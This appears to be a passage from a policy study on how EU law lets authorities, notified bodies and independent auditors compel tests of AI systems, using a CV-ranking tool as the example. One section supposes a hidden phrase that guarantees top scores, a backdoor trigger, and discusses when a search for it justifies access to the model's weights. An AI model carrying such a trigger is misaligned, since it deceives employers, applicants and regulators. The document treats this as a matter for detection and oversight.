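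A company's veto over publication is worse than a right to redact, even if the company never uses it. If ten providers each commission a review and suppress the bad ones, every published review will be favourable, and outsiders will not know how many were suppressed. Delaying a review can serve the same purpose. The German Marshall Fund reports that human rights groups accused Facebook's executives of delaying and narrowing an assessment of the company's conduct in India.

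Publishing an audit's findings doesn't guarantee that the company will fix the problems. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and in their 89-page final report in July 2020 the auditors called some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. The auditors had no power to make it adopt any. For the ranking system, a duty to remedy should include a second test on CVs that the provider hasn't seen.

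Penalties have to make obstructing an audit more expensive than a bad result. If the fine for refusing access is €20,000 and the provider would lose half its customers after a public finding of discrimination, it will pay the fine. A law can also treat refusing an audit as failing it, much as a court in a discrimination case may count an employer's silence against it.

Finally, the provider needs a court that can review orders and findings. Without one, an official could demand a model's weights to settle a question that an auditor could answer by testing the model with 240 pairs of CVs, and the provider would have no remedy. EU treaties and fundamental rights also limit such orders. The duty to preserve evidence should continue while the court decides, because if every appeal suspended the whole audit, a provider could litigate until it had retired the model.

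### Three models of compulsion

A legislature can give the initiative to the company, to an authority or to outsiders.

A standing duty requires every provider to commission an audit at fixed intervals. It covers even products that nobody suspects, and the providers pay for the audits. But they know when each audit is coming, and they can choose their auditor unless the law restricts the choice. Auditors who examine the same product every year may also settle into a routine and stop looking for new faults.

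An authority with the power to test can arrive unannounced, make the provider hand over logs and order a repair, whether or not the provider agrees. But its capacity is limited. If 200 ranking products are on the market and the authority can test ten a year, each product is tested once every 20 years on average. An authority may also avoid testing products that other parts of government use.

A right of access for outsiders lets researchers, journalists and affected people pursue questions that neither the company nor the authority has thought of. AlgorithmWatch might have continued its Instagram work if it had had such a right. But outsiders usually can't enter premises or order repairs, their skills vary, and wide access increases the risk to secrets and personal data. Deciding who qualifies also takes time.

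For the ranking system, the authority's power to test is the most valuable of the three because it can lead directly to a repair. It works best when combined with the other two. Yearly audits would give the authority a basic result for every product, and the authority could use outsiders' findings to choose which ten of the 200 to test.

### A mandate for the ranking system

A law combining these models might contain the terms below. The numbers are illustrative, and the left-hand column is the checklist for comparing existing EU laws.

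| Power | What the law would say |
|---|---|
| Duty or order | An external auditor tests the system every year against a stated limit, such as a gap of 1 point between men's and women's names. The authority may order a further test at any time. |
| Trigger | The first audit takes place before the first sale. A new model, new scoring instructions or a credible complaint triggers another. |
| Access | The auditor gets scores for any CV she submits. Employers supply scores and available data on sex for real applicants. If she finds a gap, the provider gives her logs, separate components and, if necessary, training data. |
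| Unidentified, unthrottled queries | She may use ordinary customer accounts without telling the provider which ones, and may make at least 500 uploads a week. |
| Preservation | The provider keeps every version in working order, with its logs, for two years after withdrawing it. |
| Entry and questioning | The auditor may visit the provider's offices and question the staff who built or run the system. |
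| Choice and independence | The authority assigns a qualified auditor who has no shares in the provider and has done no other work for it in the past three years. |
| Payment | Providers pay into a fund according to the number of CVs they score. The fund pays auditors a fixed fee, whatever they find. |
| Confidentiality | The auditor keeps code, weights and personal data secret, but may give evidence to the authority and the courts. |
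| Publication | She publishes the method, the gaps and their margins of error within 60 days. The provider may request the removal of specific secrets, and she states what kind of material she removed. |
| Duty to remedy | The provider corrects a breach within 90 days, and the auditor tests again with new CVs. If the breach remains, the authority may suspend sales. |
| Penalties | Fines rise with turnover. A provider that obstructs the audit fails it. |
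| Court review | The provider may challenge any order or finding, but must preserve the evidence in the meantime. |

A law that lacks one of these powers may still be useful, depending on which one it lacks. Without access or preservation, auditors may be unable to test the system. Without a publication rule, an authority can still make the provider repair the system, but applicants who lost out will struggle to learn that they have a claim. If providers choose and pay their own auditors, the audits can still be sound, but readers will have less reason to believe the favourable ones.

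## Limits that EU law sets on compelled audits

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article mentions audits of AI systems. A provider could therefore challenge the mandate sketched above by arguing that the EU had no power to adopt it. It could also accept the law but challenge a particular audit order as a breach of its fundamental rights.

### The power to legislate

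The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows the European Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works better. A measure based on this article must remove real obstacles to trade or noticeable distortions of competition. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on ashtrays and parasols did nothing to help trade between member states.

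An audit duty for ranking systems would have a better chance. If France allowed a 1-point gap between men's and women's names, Germany allowed 2 points, and each required its own test, a provider would need two audits to sell one product. The Court also accepts laws that mainly aim to protect people, as long as they meet the conditions on trade.

Article 114 can support orders to individual companies too. After the financial crisis, the EU allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in emergencies to restrict short selling, which means selling shares one doesn't own in the hope of profiting when the price falls. The United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul this power, and Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court, agreed. According to Repasi's *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2014), Jääskinen thought that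 replacing national decisions with EU decisions was not harmonisation, and that the right basis was Article 352, which requires all governments to agree. But the Court accepted Article 114 in its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), even for decisions directed at particular market participants. An order requiring the ranking system's provider to open a test account would be such a decision.

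Harmonisation also takes power away from member states. According to its first recital, the AI Act prevents them from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises such restrictions. Since the Act lets the provider of a hiring system assess its own product, a national law requiring an external audit before sale would probably conflict with it. A government can ask the Commission to approve a stricter new rule under Article 114 TFEU, but only if the rule is based on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and addresses a problem specific to that country. Biased CV ranking would probably fail the last condition, since it occurs in many countries.

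Article 2(11) of the Act is more promising because it allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers with regard to employers' use of AI. A member state might therefore forbid employers to use a ranking system that no outsider has tested, or a trade union might negotiate such a rule. But it isn't clear that someone who has only applied for a job counts as a worker. A provider could also argue that if the rule means nobody can sell an unaudited product, it is really a rule about marketing.

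### How much power an auditor may have

A law that makes an auditor's findings binding gives the auditor some public power. The leading case on delegating such power, *Meroni* (1958), concerned an Italian steelmaker's payments into a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run the scheme. Repasi notes that the High Authority didn't control how these bodies used their powers, and that nobody could challenge their acts before the Court. Patrin (2021), who studied the case file, identifies judicial protection as the core issue.

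The Court allowed institutions to delegate "clearly defined executive powers" whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy. As Simoncini (2025) explains, the delegating institution also had to supervise how those powers were used, and the Court's later *Romano* judgment ruled out giving agencies regulatory powers.

The short-selling judgment relaxed these rules for EU agencies. ESMA could use its discretion because the law set conditions for it. There had to be a threat to financial markets that had cross-border implications and that national authorities had failed to deal with. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months. In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board* on the powers of the Board,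 the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The Board reports that the Court confirmed its power to decide, without another institution's endorsement, not to put a failing bank through the EU's resolution procedure.

In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, Mariniello (2026) describes auditing, testing and inspecting as more technical powers, which are easier to delegate than judging whether a company has done enough about "systemic risks", a task that involves more discretion. He recommends an independent agency to enforce the DSA, partly to protect enforcement from American trade threats, but considers the idea unsuitable for the AI Act for now. The AI Act requires an assessment in 2029 of whether an agency is needed.

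A private auditor is in a weaker position than an agency. In the short-selling case, the Court stressed that ESMA was an EU body created by the legislature, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private. The stricter *Meroni* rule therefore probably still applies to a private firm that exercises an EU institution's powers. If the law limits the gap to 1 point and prescribes the test and the margin of error, an auditor who finds a gap of 1.4 points has exercised little discretion. If the law requires only "appropriate" fairness, she would be making policy when she decided what that means.

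It is safer for the auditor to report and a public authority to decide, because the provider can then challenge the decision in court. But the authority must be able to question the report. In *Meroni*, the High Authority adopted the private bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them, and the Court treated this as a real transfer of power.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act mostly follows this design. It allows the AI Office to appoint independent auditors to assist it, but the AI Office makes the decisions. For systems under the AI Office's supervision that need a third-party assessment before sale, the amendment requires the Commission to entrust the assessment to notified bodies. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if they do it badly. *Meroni* concerns powers that EU institutions delegate, so when a national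 authority appoints an auditor, national constitutional law sets most of the limits.

### The audited company's rights

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU institutions, and national authorities when they implement EU law. Under Article 52(1), they may limit a Charter right if the limit is set out in law, preserves the essence of the right, and is proportionate to a public interest or to the protection of other people's rights. Companies can rely on many Charter rights, though often less fully than individuals.

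**Business premises.** In *Hoechst* (1989), a chemicals company had refused to admit the Commission's competition inspectors. The Court of Justice held that the protection of the home didn't cover business premises, but that any intrusion needed a legal basis and could not be arbitrary or disproportionate. The European Court of Human Rights extended the protection of the home to company offices in *Société Colas Est* (2002), and the Court of Justice took account of this later that year in *Roquette Frères*. A national court asked to authorise force may check whether the measure is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is needed. The 2026 amendment applies the same test to AI Office inspections. These limits don't affect an auditor who tests the ranking system through a customer account, because she doesn't enter the company's premises.

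**Freedom to conduct a business.** *Sky Österreich* (2013) is the closest precedent for compulsory access. Sky had paid millions for exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football, but EU law required it to let other broadcasters use up to 90 seconds for news reports. Sky could charge them only the extra cost of providing access to the signal, which was zero. The Court upheld the rule because Sky could still exploit its rights commercially, and the public's access to information outweighed Sky's interest in higher payment. By the same reasoning, a provider that can still sell its ranking system will struggle to show that a limited number of free test queries violates its freedom to conduct a business.

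**Property and trade secrets.** Sky also argued that the news rule violated its right to property. The Court rejected this because the rule already existed when Sky bought the broadcasting rights. A provider that launches a product after an audit duty takes effect would face the same objection. A separate directive protects trade secrets, but it leaves intact any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose them to authorities in the public interest.

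The Court addressed such secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A woman had been refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the company that made it would not fully explain the assessment, citing trade secrets. The Court held that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a national court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason to withhold information from an authority, though it can justify restricting who else sees it.

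**Self-incrimination.** In *Orkem* (1989), the Commission had questioned a French chemicals company about a suspected cartel. The Court held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help prove an infringement, but doesn't have to give answers that amount to admitting one. An authority could therefore require the provider of the ranking system to hand over its internal bias tests, but not to answer the question "Did you discriminate against women?"

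Individuals have stronger protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man for insider dealing and added €50,000 for refusing to answer questions about it. The Court held that a person may stay silent, even about facts, if the answers could expose him to criminal liability or to a penalty of a criminal nature. This right does not allow him to skip or delay a hearing. An engineer at an AI provider could rely on the judgment if her answers could expose her personally to such a penalty, but not just to spare her employer a fine.

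These cases concern answers and documents, while an input/output test produces new evidence. The European Court of Human Rights has long distinguished forced statements from material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as breath or blood samples. Scores for test CVs resemble a breath sample more than a confession, since nobody at the company has to state anything. This comparison is weaker if the order requires staff to explain in writing why the scores differ.

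**The right to be heard.** In *Sopropé* (2008), a customs case, the Court held that an authority must let a company comment effectively on the evidence before taking a decision that significantly affects its interests. Before an authority suspends sales, the provider should see the test CVs, the scores and the calculation, so that it can point out, for example, that the auditor used an outdated version. The provider isn't entitled to advance notice of the test. The AI Office must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it access to the file before it takes a decision, subject to the protection of other parties' business secrets.

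### Two orders under the proportionality test

When a company challenges a law on a technical subject, the Court gives the legislature wide discretion and mainly asks whether the measure is manifestly inappropriate. The Court can examine an individual order more closely. For example, an authority that suspects women's names lower scores in the ranking system could order the provider to accept the 80 uploads in the earlier protocol, or to hand over the model's weights.

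| Step | Order to accept 80 uploads | Order to hand over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does a law provide for it? | Yes, if it names test access and says who may order it | Doubtful if it mentions only "relevant information" |
| Does the essence of the right survive? | Yes, the provider keeps its secrets and its customers | Probably, if the auditor must keep the weights secret |
| Is there a legitimate aim? | Yes, equal treatment of applicants | Yes, the same aim |
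| Is the order suitable? | Yes, matched CVs measure the effect of a name | Only partly, because the weights don't include the CV reader or the cut-off |
| Is it necessary? | Probably | No, because scores would answer the question |
| Is the burden reasonable? | Yes, the provider loses some computing time | A leak could destroy much of the product's value |

The provider would probably challenge the first order as unnecessary, since an authority must choose the least intrusive measure that works equally well. The provider might offer its own test results, but the authority couldn't rule out that the provider had left out the bad ones. Past applications would be less work to supply, but they can't isolate the effect of a name. The provider might also propose 100 scores instead of 24,000, but 100 would leave too wide a margin of error. An order for unlimited queries would go too far, because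 an auditor who needs 80 uploads has no use for millions of scores, and someone could use those scores to train an imitation of the product.

The second order fails the necessity test, but it might pass if the authority suspected something else. Suppose a former employee reports that a hidden phrase in a CV guarantees top marks. A serious search for that phrase requires the weights, but the authority should still first consider letting the auditor run her search on the provider's servers. It could justify taking a copy of the weights if it had evidence that the provider was manipulating those servers, or if the provider refused to give workable access. If the product uses a language model that another company runs, the provider may not have the weights, and the authority would need legal power over that company.

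### Sensitive data in bias tests

An auditor who compares groups of real applicants needs data on which group each applicant belongs to. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't among them, so she can compare men's and women's scores under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but she needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid this requirement, because the Court held in a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait are also protected.

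Article 4a of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendment added, provides such a basis for detecting and correcting bias. The Act previously had one only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, such as employers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It already applies, so the provider of the ranking system can test for ethnic bias before the high-risk requirements take effect in December 2027. For deployers and for systems outside the high-risk class, the article permits such tests but doesn't require them.

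The AI Act allows the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are insufficient. Invented CVs are enough to test the effect of a name, so this exception wouldn't justify using real applicants' ethnicity for that test. It might justify using their ethnicity to measure the gap in results between real groups. The Act also requires security measures, restricted access and a written record of why the data were necessary.

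Article 4a does not cover external auditors, and one of its conditions is that the data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". An auditor with no contract with the company is almost certainly another party. A contractor who works only on the provider's instructions has a better argument that it isn't one, because the GDPR doesn't class such a "processor" as a third party. But "other parties" is a wider phrase than "third party", and an auditor who takes instructions from the provider isn't very independent.

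The independent auditor can have the provider run her analysis and send back only totals for each group, but she then has to trust the result. She could also ask applicants for their explicit consent, but her sample would then include only volunteers. A legislature could solve the problem properly by using the GDPR's provision for laws that serve a substantial public interest to give auditors their own legal basis, with safeguards.

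The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who arrives later can therefore check the correction only with new data. A law that requires companies to preserve evidence would need to address its conflict with this deletion requirement.

### Source code in trade agreements

The EU has also accepted limits in its trade agreements. Its 2019 agreement with Japan and its 2021 agreement with the United Kingdom forbid each side from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person or company of the other side. These clauses are meant to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to give up their technology. A Berlin company couldn't invoke them against an audit in Germany, but a Japanese provider might ask its government to invoke them.

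In *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for the German consumer federation vzbv, Irion (2021) argues that the clause the EU was then proposing at the World Trade Organization (WTO) would have covered both source code audits and input/output audits. In her view, it would have protected algorithms and the interfaces that auditors need. She warns that it could conflict with giving researchers access to platform data and with assessing high-risk AI before sale.

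Her argument is convincing for an order to disclose source code, but much less so for input/output tests. An auditor who uploads CVs and reads the scores gets what every customer gets and never sees the code. Weights are an intermediate case because no programmer wrote them, but a provider could argue that they are part of the software the clause protects.

Even an audit that falls under a source-code clause may be lawful under an exception. Irion points to those in the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which allow measures necessary for purposes such as public order, health and privacy, if they don't discriminate arbitrarily between countries. The agreement with the United Kingdom also exempts certain demands by courts, competition authorities and regulators concerned with users' safety online. More recent agreements have exceptions that fit audits better. Under the agreement with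 New Zealand, in force since 2024, regulators and conformity assessment bodies may obtain source code to check compliance with laws, including those on non-discrimination and bias, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore has a similar exception. The text that WTO negotiators published in 2024 omits the clause that worried Irion.

These exceptions mainly protect demands by public bodies and officially recognised assessors. If an independent auditor needs a foreign provider's source code, it is therefore legally safest for a public authority to request the code and have the auditor examine it on the authority's behalf.

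## Third-party checks of high-risk AI before it is sold

Before a provider sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, it must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 of the AI Act. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own system. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, then grants or refuses a certificate. Hiring systems, such as one that ranks applicants, need only internal control, so providers can sell them without an external audit.

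### Which systems need a notified body

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the law firm's consolidated text of the current rules.

| System | Procedure | External check before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and the other Annex III uses except biometrics | Internal control | No |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Only if the provider wants one |
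| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Notified body | Yes |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law | Depends on the product |

The biometric group covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features or infer their emotions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use such a system, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. Adding emotion recognition to the ranking system wouldn't lead to a check by a notified body, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates too.

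A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which have the same effect.

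For regulated products, the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment under the product's own law. The European Union's 2026 amendments clarify that a product doesn't need a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. Toy makers, for example, may check their own toys if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards. When a toy contains an AI safety component, they may still do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards don't exist yet, so for now the maker of such a toy would probably need a notified body.

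### How the provider checks itself

Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules and uses its technical documentation to assess whether the product complies. It also confirms that the design process and the plans for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

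Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and Article 10 requires it to examine the data for possible bias. But the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds. It could allow a gap of 5 points between results for men's and women's names, measure a gap of 4 and declare the system compliant. An authority might later decide that the 5-point limit was too high, but nobody outside the company has to see the result before the first sale. The database entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, but no test results.

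According to Recital 125, the Act limits third-party assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety and the risks of uses such as hiring are different. That is a sensible reason not to send every AI system to a product-safety laboratory. It is less convincing for the ranking system, because testers have used matched applications for decades and a competent laboratory could learn the method quickly.

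In 2021 Mökander and colleagues called for stronger safeguards around internal checks and for criteria precise enough to verify. For the ranking system, the precise criteria may matter more than the safeguards. If the law doesn't limit the gap between men's and women's scores, even a strict notified body will find it hard to justify refusing a certificate.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to hiring systems by delegated act, without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The European Parliament or the Council could block the act by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

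A provider that wants an outside opinion has to buy one separately. It might seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. But the certificate covers the company's management system and doesn't establish that its product scores men and women equally. Neither standard is harmonised under the AI Act, so the certificate can't replace the conformity assessment.

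### What a notified body may see and test

If the Commission did move hiring systems to Annex VII, the notified body's access to the ranking system would widen in stages:

1. **Documents.** The provider submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management. It also declares that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body.
2. **Data sets.** Where relevant and necessary, the body gets full access to the data used for training, validation and testing, if appropriate through a remote connection.
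3. **Tests.** The body may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. **The trained model.** The body may get access to the model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for the request.

A notified body starts with the provider's files and may never run the system, whereas an input/output auditor would start by running it. If the provider's test report looks convincing, the body can certify the ranking system without uploading any CVs. This is a weakness if Cen and Alur are right that documents and training data can't establish how a particular model behaves. But a body that decides to test could carry out all 80 uploads in the earlier protocol, or order the provider to do so, and Annex VII sets no limit on the number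 of queries.

The rule on access to the model makes sense for most questions about the ranking system, since few of them require the weights. If the body did need the weights, for example to search for a hidden trigger, the provider might dispute whether the body had tried everything else. But the provider would have a strong reason to settle the dispute quickly, because it couldn't sell the system without the certificate.

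A certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, and the provider can apply to extend it, subject to a reassessment. A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons, and the provider can appeal. If the problem is in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Notified bodies must also tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to keep applying to different bodies until it finds a lenient one.

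### Audits and changes after certification

Mökander and colleagues noticed that the 2021 draft mentioned audits mostly in its annexes. One of those passages remains in Annex VII, which requires the notified body to carry out "periodic audits" of the provider's quality management. The provider must give the body access to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. During an audit, the body may choose to retest a certified system. Annex VII doesn't say how often audits must take place or require unannounced visits. The body gives the audit report to the provider, and no one has to publish it.

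A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, whichever procedure applied the first time. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Monthly retraining of the ranking system on new hiring data isn't a substantial modification if the documentation describes the retraining in advance, including how performance may change. An unplanned replacement of the underlying language model could be one, since bias can change from one model to the next, as Gao and colleagues found.

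Under Annex VII, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider makes this decision itself. A provider can therefore be tempted to describe its planned changes very broadly from the start to avoid a new assessment.

### The shortage of standards and notified bodies

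The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month.

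Complying with EN 18286 doesn't help a biometric provider avoid assessment by a notified body. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17, which concerns how the provider runs its organisation. The choice of procedure depends on standards for the system itself, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. If those standards and the common specifications are still missing when the requirements take effect in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body. The delay in writing standards could lead to more external assessments than the legislature intended.

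For the ranking system, a standard on bias could prescribe a matched-CV test and a maximum gap, or it could let providers choose a suitable metric. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). People who might face discrimination have good reason to want to see the drafts, because a company that follows the final standard will be presumed to comply with the law.

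Notified bodies are behind schedule as well. A body first applies to a national notifying authority, which checks its competence and independence and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They then have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it doesn't. This process can't start until a member state has appointed an authority, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported the same problem for bodies that wanted to assess medical devices containing AI. It is unclear how many bodies have obtained a designation since then, though the Commission must keep a public list. If the list has no body for biometric systems in December 2027, and standards are still missing,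 providers will have no ordinary way to bring new biometric systems to market.

The 2026 amendments are meant to relieve the shortage. Where a product law offers a combined procedure, a body can now apply once for designation under both that law and the AI Act. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. Existing notified bodies for products may also assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act, if the authorities have already checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

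According to the recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the requirements for AI in products take effect in August 2028. A body that waits until the last day to apply might therefore have to stop assessing AI when manufacturers need it most.

### Assessments for the AI Office

The amendments also change who arranges some assessments. The AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large platforms and search engines. Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessments these systems need. The provider applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to notified bodies.

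This will probably affect few products. AI in regulated products is mostly outside the AI Office's supervision, and most Annex III uses don't need a third-party assessment. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition tool whose maker also trained the model behind it. If the same company sold a ranking system, the AI Office would supervise it, but the company would still do its own assessment before sale.

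The change could make assessments more independent for the few products affected. Providers ordinarily choose their own notified body, but here the Commission appears to choose it. The provider still pays the body directly, unlike in the Gujarat pollution experiment, where auditors were paid from a central pool.

### Independence and the PIP scandal

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though they may use assessed systems they need for their own work. They may not do consultancy that could conflict with their independence. The body must have enough qualified staff, keep providers' information confidential and take out liability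 insurance, unless the state bears the liability. If a body breaks these rules, the notifying authority can suspend or withdraw its designation. But Article 31 doesn't prevent a body from depending on fees from the providers it assesses, or from assessing the same provider for decades.

A notified body could meet all these conditions and still miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants containing cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went into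 liquidation.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown which silicone PIP was using. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical devices directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages from them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other patients.

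The EU has since tightened the rules for medical devices, including those that contain AI. A 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices. Annex VII of the AI Act has no equivalent requirement, so a maker of face-recognition software may know about every audit in advance.

For software, an unannounced test through an ordinary customer's account would be more useful than an unannounced factory visit. Annex VII allows additional tests during periodic audits, but doesn't expressly allow the notified body to hide its identity. A body that wanted to test this way would be wise to include permission in its contract with the provider.

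*Schmitt* concerned a different law, but national courts may well apply its reasoning to the AI Act, which also aims to protect people who have no contract with the notified body. If a stadium turned away a football fan because a certified face-recognition system mistook her for a banned supporter, she could win damages from the notified body only if national law allowed such claims, and she would probably have to prove that the body had ignored signs of a fault. Outside researchers could help create that proof by sending the body the results of a well-documented output test showing high error rates, since the body could then hardly claim that it had no reason to investigate.

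## Tests that public authorities can order on deployed systems

The provider of the ranking system assesses its own product before sale. The first outsider with legal power to check it will therefore probably be a public authority, and employers will already be using the system by then. That authority is usually a national market surveillance authority, but the AI Office takes its place for certain systems. Data protection authorities have separate powers under the GDPR.

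### Powers over any product

The EU wrote the Market Surveillance Regulation mainly for physical goods. Article 14(4) of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024) lists the powers that every member state must give its authorities. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends the word "product" to AI systems, so these powers also cover software that customers use only through a browser.

| Power | How an authority could use it on the ranking system |
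|---|---|
| Demand documents, data and technical information, wherever the company stores them | Obtain score logs and the provider's own bias tests |
| Demand information on distribution and on models with the same technical characteristics | Learn which employers use the system, and which older versions share its design |
| Inspect without notice and enter business premises | Visit the office where engineers test new versions |
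| Acquire samples, if necessary under a cover identity, then inspect and reverse-engineer them | Buy a licence in the name of an invented employer |
| Require a correction, restrict or stop sales, and impose penalties | Make the provider replace the scoring model |

A member state may let its authority use these powers directly, or make it go through another public body or a court. The authority must act proportionately. Before it issues a "measure, decision or order", it has to give the company at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is urgent. A provider that receives a draft order to open a test account therefore has at least two weeks to prepare for the test, but an authority that buys a licence instead doesn't have to warn anyone.

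If the provider is in another country, the authority can ask its counterpart there for information and should receive it within 30 days. The counterpart may refuse if helping would substantially impair its own work, and an understaffed authority could easily make that argument. Member states may let authorities reclaim the cost of testing from the company, but only in cases of non-compliance, so the authority pays for the test if the ranking system passes.

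### What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems

Article 74(12) of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. With a hiring system's training data, an authority could check whether recruiters had rejected women with career breaks more often than similar men.

Under Article 74(13), the authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons for its request, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found that tests and checks based on the data and documentation don't settle the question. Source code reveals little about how a trained model scores CVs, but this provision, unlike the rules for notified bodies, doesn't mention the trained model or its parameters. An authority that wanted the weights would probably have to rely on its general power to demand data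 and technical information, and the provider could reply that weights deserve at least as much protection as code.

### Testing under a cover identity

An authority that suspects the provider of treating known testers differently could try using its power to acquire samples under a cover identity. A sample is normally an object, though, such as a doll that an inspector buys in a shop and takes to a laboratory. If she buys access to the ranking system, she gets an account, and the system stays on the provider's servers.

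The power probably still covers such an account. Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets authorities carry out inspections and covert sampling remotely, which would be of limited use if it excluded systems that run online. The same power also allows reverse engineering, and uploading matched CVs to see what changes the score is a mild form of that.

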